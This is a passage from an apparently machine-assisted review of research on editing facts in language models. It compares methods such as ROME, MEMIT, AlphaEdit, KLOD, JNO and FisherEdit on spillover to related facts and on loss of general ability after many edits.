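The models nearly always applied the edit to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. They did much worse on the edit's other consequences. With ROME in GPT-2, accuracy was 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on both kinds of composition. These edits also changed facts that should have stayed the same. Relation specificity was 37.6%, so the model lost more than three fifths of its correct answers about other properties of the same subject.

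Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method. In most of the ROME failures, the edit had changed the model's answer, but to a wrong or unrelated one, or to something like "unknown". The model had kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them.

Cohen and colleagues also tested leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in a prompt that began with "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark. The models could therefore work out many consequences that the weight edits failed to produce. But this method also disturbed facts that should have stayed the same, with GPT-3 scoring 73.1% on relation specificity for the recent facts. Some of the errors after a weight edit may likewise come from conflict between new and old information rather than from damage to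 the other facts.

RippleEdits and CounterFact test different kinds of related facts for spillover, and a good score on one kind does not guarantee a good score on the other. CounterFact tests facts about other subjects that share the edited fact's old answer, much as the feminine dative shares "der" with the masculine nominative. The relation specificity test in RippleEdits keeps the subject and changes the question, which is more like putting the same noun in another case. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, 76% of CounterFact's plain neighbour prompts passed, but the relation specificity score was half that. The gap may partly reflect the scoring, because RippleEdits requires the model to write out the answer, while CounterFact only requires one word to be more likely than another.

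Newer editors still have this problem. Huang and colleagues tested five methods in GPT-J and found that, on average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, while the model's answers went from correct to wrong for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The two rates do not always rise together. GLAME made the most wanted changes (68.2%) and the fewest unwanted ones (54.5%), while AlphaEdit made nearly as many wanted changes (66.8%) but the most unwanted ones (71.2%).

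AlphaEdit's result is surprising because the method restricts its weight changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. It estimates those directions from a large sample of general text, so they may not protect the facts most closely related to the edit.

### Probability moved among other words

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) traces part of the problem to the ordinary training loss, which rewards a higher probability for the new answer but not keeping the other words in proportion to one another. In the earlier example with "der", "ein", "mein" and "die", one full training step on the scores raises "die" from 0.6% to about 3%. Among the other three words, the share of "der" falls from 84% to 72%, and that of "mein" rises from 4% to 8%, although the edit had nothing to do with "mein".

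KLOD replaces the ordinary loss with the sum of three parts:

loss = target part + 0.6 × other-words part + 1.2 × prompt part

The target part is the amount by which the log-odds of the new answer, log(p / (1 − p)), fall short of the log-odds of a chosen threshold, normally 85%. It is zero once the probability p reaches that threshold, whereas ordinary training would keep pushing p towards 100%.

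For the other-words part, KLOD leaves out the new answer, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the KL divergence from the original model. Raising the score of "die" alone gives a divergence of zero, because the other words keep their proportions. The training step described above gives about 0.04. The prompt part applies the same kind of penalty to the model's predictions at earlier positions in the text, but over the whole vocabulary.

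Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits to each model and compared KLOD with LocFT-BF, which fine-tunes the same layer with the ordinary loss. Locality here is the percentage of predictions on other prompts that match the original model's first choice. ZsRE is a set of factual questions.

| Model and data | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
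| Llama 3, CounterFact | KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, ZsRE | KLOD | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, CounterFact | KLOD | 99.6 | 68.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.9 | 88.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, ZsRE | KLOD | 99.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |

KLOD greatly improves locality, but more than half of the CounterFact predictions still changed in both models. The threshold controls a trade-off much like the one for edit strength. Raising it to nearly 100% in Llama 3 increased generality on CounterFact from 47.4% to 62.4% but reduced locality from 44.8% to 19.5%.

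The improvement comes mainly from the two penalties. On CounterFact with Llama 3, the target part alone gave a locality of 2.0%. Adding only the prompt penalty raised this to 9.2%, and adding only the other-words penalty raised it to 41.3%. On ZsRE, adding either penalty alone gave more than 80%.

The difference between the datasets may have to do with how unlikely the new answer was before the edit. On CounterFact, adding the other-words part raised locality by 45.7 points for the quarter of edits with the least likely new answers and by 33.3 points for the quarter with the most likely ones. ZsRE showed no clear trend. The German edits resemble the CounterFact ones in this respect, since "die" is usually very unlikely before a masculine nominative noun.

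Jeong and colleagues also counted how often a changed prediction became the edit's own new answer. The table shows this for Llama 3, as a percentage of all predictions tested:

| Data | Training | Changed to the edit's new answer | Changed to something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Target part only | 19.0 | 79.0 |
| CounterFact | Full KLOD | 12.0 | 43.2 |
| ZsRE | Target part only | 0.09 | 49.0 |
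| ZsRE | Full KLOD | 0.05 | 13.5 |

A test that measured only the new answer would have missed most of the CounterFact damage and nearly all of the ZsRE damage. The effect-size tables in the German study cover only the new article, so they could miss similar damage.

In these figures, "something else" may include answers introduced by the other 2,999 edits, because Jeong and colleagues compared each prediction only with the new answer from its own edit. After so many edits, some of the changes may also be broad degradation rather than spillover. A single edit, like those in the German study, could produce a different pattern.

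### Planning an edit together with its neighbours

KLOD does not need to know which facts are related to the edit. Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach with Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which starts from two lists: related facts that should change and related facts that should stay. Before changing any weights, it plans the edited layer's output for the target and for every fact that should change. Let kᵢ be the key of fact i, W the layer's weights and vᵢ the planned output. The plan minimises

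sum of −log P(new answer i) + 1.2 × sum of (1 + dᵢ) × |vᵢ − W kᵢ|² + 0.9 × sum of sᵢⱼ × |vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each planned output close to the current one, W kᵢ. dᵢ is the highest absolute cosine similarity between the fact's key and the key of any fact that should stay the same, so the penalty is stronger where leakage is more likely. In the third term, sᵢⱼ is large when two facts that should change have similar keys. This term draws their planned outputs together, because producing very different outputs from similar keys would require a large weight change.

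JNO then checks whether the planned outputs would actually produce the new answers. If the target or more than one related fact fails this check, JNO refuses the edit. In Llama 3, it refused 3.7% of the requests, and Huang and colleagues included these in the scores. The table gives results for 839 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits:

| Method | Reliability | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
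|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method on each test | 99.2 | 63.1 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| JNO without the second term | 94.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| JNO without the third term | 95.0 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 66.5 |

Removing the second term mainly harms facts that should stay the same, while removing the third mainly harms facts that should change. The two kinds of side effect can therefore be controlled partly separately, and reducing one does not have to make the other worse.

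The other methods received the same related facts, so JNO's advantage does not come from extra information. But all of these results depend on the quality of the list of related facts. In a check of 200 edits from each of three datasets, 89.7% of the lists had no invalid or conflicting entries among the facts examined. The check could not show how many related facts were missing from the lists, and JNO may protect those facts less well.

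For German articles, the list would be easy to write because the other ten cells and their correct articles are known in advance. It would be harder to find outputs that separate the cells, especially if the model's keys for "der" in the masculine nominative and the feminine dative are nearly the same.

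## What knowledge-editing studies find about general ability

An edit that disturbs related facts may still leave a model able to reason, follow instructions and answer questions on other subjects. Whether it does depends partly on how many edits the model has received. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that editing facts often weakened reasoning, inference and question answering. In *Model editing at scale leads to gradual and catastrophic forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli studied sequential editing, which applies many edits to the same model without resetting it. The German study made each edit to a fresh copy of the original model, so experiments with few edits are the closest comparison.

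### From one edit to a hundred

Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Before editing, it correctly answered 15.5% of factual questions unrelated to the edit. After a single edit, accuracy fell to 13.5% with AlphaEdit, 3% with ROME and 2% with FT-L. The model had to write out its answers, as in RippleEdits.

Reasoning declined less at first. Ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by only 2.7 points, but 100 edits lowered it to almost zero. AlphaEdit caused little loss even after 100 edits, while MEND, which trains a second network to make the edits, reduced accuracy to zero after ten.

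Ten edits can also change what a model writes about. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) applied ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B and gave the original and edited models the same prompts. For each group of related prompts, a language model compared about 20 pairs of responses and described how they differed. Another language model used the description to score new responses without being told which model had written them. Pope and colleagues kept a description only if these scores separated the two models significantly after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

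On BOLD, a set of prompts designed to bring out stereotypes, about 37 of 50 descriptions passed. The edited model's text often drifted to Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the new topics probably came from the edits. A conventional test comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token showed almost no change.

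The drift was noticeable but not extreme. For a pair of responses, one from each model, the scores gave the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The procedure does not always find a difference; on personality prompts, it found none between a model and a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

### Batches of edits in masked diffusion models

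Masked diffusion language models are the closest current relatives of BERT among chatbots. Like BERT, they learn to fill in masked tokens, but their training masks anywhere from none to all of the tokens instead of a fixed 15%. They generate text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over several steps.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA (eight billion weights) and Dream (seven billion). They measured general ability on six tasks, including grammar, inference and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. LLaDA averaged 76.3% before editing and between 76.0% and 76.7% after edits with targets of two to four tokens, while Dream's average rose from 70.5% to between 71.0% and 72.3%.

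Larger batches gave less steady results for Dream. With an improved version of the method, Dream averaged 68.0% after 500 simultaneous edits, 68.5% after 1,000 and 70.8% after 2,000. The loss shrank as the number of edits grew, so it looks more like noise than accumulating damage.

The test is probably too small to show whether editing harms general ability. Every average matches the mean of six whole-number percentages, which suggests that each task had only 100 examples. The margin of error on each average would then be about 3.5 points, although a paired test on the same examples could detect smaller losses. Opposite changes on individual tasks also cancel out in the average. In one condition, Dream's inference score fell from 69% to 62% while its grammar score rose from 71% to 78%.

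Park and Jo also made 100 single edits from RippleEdits to each model. Relation specificity, the accuracy on other facts about the edited subject, was 65% to 73% for LLaDA and 51% to 56% for Dream. Two left-to-right models edited with MEMIT scored 65% and 41%. One edit can therefore disturb many facts about its subject, even in models whose general scores hardly change after hundreds of edits. These figures cover only successful edits, which ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100, so we cannot tell from them which model has the least spillover.

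Many edits failed because the new answer had several tokens. On another dataset, the success rate in LLaDA fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. Park and Jo had calculated each edit with the whole answer masked, but the model fills in a long answer over several steps, with some tokens already visible at the later ones. Including these partly filled states in the calculation raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73%. This problem does not arise when an edit changes a single masked word, such as "der".

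### AlphaEdit and the null space

An example shows how AlphaEdit restricts the direction of the weight change. Suppose a stored fact's key, its input to the edited layer, is (1, 0) and the key of the fact to be edited is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8, so the smallest successful edit would change the layer's output for the stored fact by 80% as much as for the target.

AlphaEdit would remove the part of the weight change that responds to the first number in the key, so the stored fact's output would stay the same however large the edit is. But the edit would then have to work entirely through the second number, 0.6, which requires a weight change about 1.67 times as large. Protecting one fact can therefore make the side effects on others worse. For example, a third fact with the key (0, 1) would now receive 167% of the target's change instead of 60%.

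In a real model, AlphaEdit finds the directions that the keys from its sample of general text hardly use. Weight changes confined to those directions have almost no effect on the sampled keys. Mathematicians call the set of directions with no effect at all the null space. A table of numbers called a projector, P, removes everything outside it. AlphaEdit then chooses the change Δ that minimises

|(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁|² + |ΔP Kₚ|² + λ|ΔP|²

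W holds the layer's weights. The first term makes the keys of the new facts, K₁, produce the desired outputs, V₁. The second preserves the facts introduced by earlier edits, whose keys are Kₚ. The third, weighted by λ, keeps the whole change small.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and added five newer models. Each model received 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often, in percent, the model preferred the new answer and how often it gave the right answer about neighbouring facts.

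| Model | New answer preferred | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

AlphaEdit worked in the three original models, both Llama 3.2 models and Qwen2.5, but only Qwen2.5 kept nearly all of its neighbouring facts. It failed in Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma 2 rescales the edited layer's output in a way that AlphaEdit's calculation ignores. Phi-3 scored close to chance even before editing, so its results are weak evidence about the method.

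### Up to 10,000 edits in sequence

The original AlphaEdit study stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 in four models. The table shows the percentage of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
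| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Guessing between the old and new answers would give a score near 50%. All four models seem to have collapsed by 5,000 edits, but GPT-J's later recovery casts doubt on that measurement. The reported standard errors imply that each test covered every fact edited so far. At least 96% of GPT-J's first 5,000 facts must therefore have passed after 10,000 edits, although only 48% passed after 5,000. Editing other facts should not restore the ones that had failed. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artifact of the evaluation, but the arithmetic makes some kind of fault likely.

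Separate benchmarks give better evidence of a decline in Llama 3 8B. Suresh and Hariharan report F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the score started above 0.8, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. On MMLU, it fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. A model that always chose the same option out of four would also score 0.1 if F1 is averaged over the options, so Llama's answers may no longer have depended on the questions.

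Llama 3 8B also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones after about 5,000 edits. Llama 3.2 3B lost most of its BoolQ score within the first few thousand edits. GPT-J declined least, but its scores on some tasks, including MMLU, were low to begin with.

The edited models' text was often incoherent after only 2,000 edits, even though their probability-based scores matched those in the original study. Suresh and Hariharan found a possible bug in the text-generation code. Working around it seemed to fix the unedited models' output but not the edited models' output, so they could not determine whether AlphaEdit or the software caused the incoherence.

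Collapse can also come much earlier. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) applied the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5 7B in three different orders. Accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%, fell from 62.8% to 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.8%. With batches of 200 edits, it fell only to 57.5%, and with batches of 50 it fell to 22.8%. Anand estimated the protected directions from a smaller text sample than in the published setting, which may have contributed to the drops. Even so, no fixed number of edits seems safe, since the order and batch size alone can determine whether accuracy collapses.

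### Limiting the size of the change

Repeated edits can make the edited weights much larger. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the sum of the absolute values of the weights in an edited layer of GPT-2 XL grew by 317% after a series of edits with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the sum by at most 0.27% in the layers they checked. Their remedy, which restricts each edit to the most important dimensions, kept over 70% of the models' general abilities.

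The size of the change may also explain most of AlphaEdit's success. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined AlphaEdit's projector in Llama 3 8B and found that it removes almost nothing. Only a few dozen of the more than 14,000 directions in a layer exceeded the threshold for protection. Switching the projector off barely changed the results at most settings of λ, but raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 turned a collapsed model into one that worked well.

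Making the projector stronger protected more neighbouring facts, but edits succeeded less often and carried over to fewer rewordings, because the removed directions also held information that the edits needed.

This finding complicates one explanation that Suresh and Hariharan offer for the decline at 5,000 edits, that the protected null space fills up. If the projector leaves nearly every direction free, the keys of earlier edits would have to fill the null space. But the edited layers in GPT-J have 16,384 directions, more than three times the number of edits, and GPT-J still scored at chance.

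FisherEdit drops the projector and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the model's predictions. It estimates each weight's importance from the gradient of the loss on 1,000 MMLU questions:

F = average of (gradient for this weight)²

penalty = λ × sum over the weights of F × (change)²

A weight with a large F strongly affects the loss, so the penalty for changing it is larger. The penalty has a basis in theory because, for small edits, the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions is approximately half the sum of F × (change)², if interactions between weights are ignored.

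FisherEdit's gains on CounterFact were small. Accuracy on neighbouring facts in Llama 3 8B was 75.7% with FisherEdit and 73.3% with AlphaEdit, and the two methods differed by less than a percentage point in Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3. FisherEdit had a larger advantage on rewordings in Qwen2.5, where it scored 71.1% and AlphaEdit scored 64.2%. Yang and colleagues also report better accuracy on general tasks with FisherEdit. Testing this on MMLU would favour FisherEdit, since the method uses MMLU questions to decide which weights to protect.

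### Weak directions in a model's representations

Ren and colleagues propose that a small weight change can do widespread damage because of what they call dimensional collapse. A layer outputs a list of thousands of numbers, which can be described as movement along thousands of directions. Dimensional collapse means that when the model processes text, this output varies a lot along some directions and very little along others.

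Suppose values along one direction typically have a size of 10, and values along another have a size of 0.01. An edit that adds 0.05 to both changes the first by 0.5% and the second by 500%. The sensitivity measure expresses this ratio for direction k:

Rₖ = |cₖ| / (σₖ / √n)

Here cₖ is the change the edit causes along the direction, n is the number of sample inputs, and σₖ measures the total variation along the direction. The typical size of a value before the edit is therefore σₖ/√n. When Rₖ is above 1, the change is larger than the original signal.

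The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- The representations vary very little along some directions.
- Each edit is small enough for a first-order estimate of its effect.
- The main directions stay roughly the same from one edit to the next.

In the worst case, every edit pushes the same way and Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits, so 1,000 edits have 1,000 times the effect of one. If the pushes were random, they would partly cancel, and 1,000 edits would have only about 32 times the effect of one (the square root of 1,000). The third assumption also fails in long sequences, where Ren and colleagues found that the weak directions shift quickly. They argue that this makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts.

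Their measurements only partly support the first assumption. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective number of directions in use was 76% to 80% of the maximum in the listed layers from 5 to 25. It fell to 50% in layer 30 and 25% in layer 31, near the end of the model. ROME and MEMIT usually edit early or middle layers, where most directions are in use. Those layers also have a few extremely weak directions, with variation tens of millions of times smaller than in the strongest one. Variation that small is hard to distinguish from rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

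The link to performance is also uncertain. Across checkpoints in a series of edits, a higher typical Rₖ went with worse accuracy on unrelated facts for ROME (rank correlation −0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73), but not for AlphaEdit (0.03). The p-values imply only nine checkpoints per method. Both Rₖ and damage tend to grow as edits accumulate, so they could be correlated even if neither caused the other. A large change along a weak direction matters only if later layers respond to it, and Rₖ does not measure whether they do. Ren and colleagues call the account a falsifiable hypothesis.

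### Spillover and capability loss side by side

Most studies measure in detail either the effects on related facts or the effects on general ability. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same edited models. They gave five models 283 updates in 48 weekly batches. The updates were findings from cancer trials, such as that one drug combination works less well than another for colon cancer. To test for spillover, they asked the models about a different condition within the same group of cancers.

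The table averages the results over the five models. The first two columns of figures give changes in percentage points. The last gives the relative loss in three categories of general ability: competence, behavioural preferences and compliance with formatting instructions. LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR continue training the model through a small set of added weights. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its updates separately.

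| Method | Updated facts | Neighbouring facts | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −37.8 | 53–82% |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | −27.3 | 26–39% |
| LoRA-Merge | +51.2 | −6.4 | 3.5–5.3% |
| O-LoRA | +62.6 | −6.3 | 5.1–5.6% |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | −4.2 | 3.5–4.9% |
| GRACE | +46.0 | −0.4 | 1.8–3.9% |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT did far more damage than continued training and made fewer of the updates successfully. Thede and colleagues describe the losses on neighbouring facts as spillover, but this is hard to establish for AlphaEdit, because a model that has lost most of its general competence would answer questions about neighbouring cancers badly even if the edits had no special connection to those cancers.

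The small losses from continued training may be partly noise. The scoring counts every decline but treats every improvement as zero, so random variation alone produces an apparent loss. GRACE, which does not change the original weights, still shows a loss of up to 3.9%, though on a smaller and noisier test.

The average for continued training also combines very different results. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 21 to 31 points in Bio-Medical-Llama-3 but changed by less than 1.5 points in the other four models. The drop could be spillover without broad degradation, but the capability scores can't confirm this because they are averaged over all five models. A 26% loss in this model alone would appear as an average loss of about 5%.

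Questions about neighbouring facts can also fail to reveal serious damage. Editing Qwen 3 with MEMIT raised its accuracy on the updates by 45.4 points and lowered its score on neighbouring facts by only 3.8 points. But its score fell by 72.6 points when it had to compare the same treatments in its own words.

### Damage that accuracy misses

Chatbots often receive documents from a search system and have to decide whether to believe them. Anand tested whether 1,000 edits change this decision for facts that the edits did not involve. He gave Qwen2.5 7B a question and a passage, then compared the probabilities of two answers:

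M = log P(answer in conflict with the model's memory) − log P(answer from memory)

A large positive or negative M means the model strongly prefers one answer. In a useful system, strong preferences should usually be right, so that the system can answer when the model is confident and decline otherwise.

The area under the risk–coverage curve measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct decisions from its mistakes. To calculate it, researchers sort the decisions by confidence, find the error rate among the most confident one, two, three and so on, and average these rates. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 75% regardless of which one it is. If the mistake is its least confident decision, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, with an average of about 0.06. If the mistake is its most confident decision, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25,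 with an average of 0.52.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random change of equal size | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA training | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Severe random change | 37.3% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

After gentle LoRA training on the 1,000 facts, MMLU accuracy did not change, but the error measure rose about 20 times as much as it did after a random change of equal size. When Anand supplied each question with correct, outdated and misleading documents, accuracy fell from 59% to 47% with LoRA and to 45% with MEMIT.

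The unchanged MMLU score is limited evidence that general ability was preserved. The scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of 400 questions with a margin of error of nearly five points. Perplexity, another standard measure, tripled, which indicates a problem. A random change with similar perplexity raised the error measure by 0.088, not much less than LoRA did. LoRA therefore differs strongly from random damage only when the two are compared on MMLU.

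MEMIT provides better evidence that editing itself causes harm. It raised perplexity only from 9.8 to 11.5 but increased the error measure more than the severe random change did. The size of such effects varies, though. Applying the same LoRA edits to Mistral 7B in three different orders gave rises of 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149.

### A single edit to a BERT-sized model

The collapse seen after hundreds or thousands of edits does not directly apply to the German study's single edits. But each GRADIEND edit changes nearly all the weights outside the prediction head, whereas ROME and MEMIT rewrite a few weight matrices. AlphaEdit's protection relies on the keys of one such matrix, so it offers no guarantee for a change spread over the whole model.

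The approximation behind FisherEdit applies to a small edit of any masked model. The shift in the target's log-probability grows in proportion to alpha, while the KL divergence on neutral text grows with alpha squared. Halving alpha should therefore halve the intended effect but remove about three quarters of the general change. This favours weak edits, as long as the intended effect remains measurable. A researcher could also calculate F on German text and use it to penalise changes to important weights while training GRADIEND, although Yang and colleagues tested such a penalty only on much larger left-to-right models.

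Some fact editors might not work in BERT without changes. BERT rescales its activations after each layer updates them, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that a similar step caused AlphaEdit to fail in Gemma 2.

The German study's neutral set could easily be used to check for the hidden damage that Anand found, because it already contains thousands of masked words with known answers. Sorting the predictions by confidence would show whether an edit makes the most confident ones less reliable, even if overall accuracy stays above the 99% limit. The gentle LoRA model would have failed the 1% limit on perplexity, but only the accuracy limit applies to masked models.

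Park and Jo tested general ability only in LLaDA and Dream, which are about 20 times as large as DiffuGPT-m, the smallest masked model they edited. DiffuGPT-m has 355 million weights, about as many as the larger BERT, but they measured only whether edits to it succeeded.
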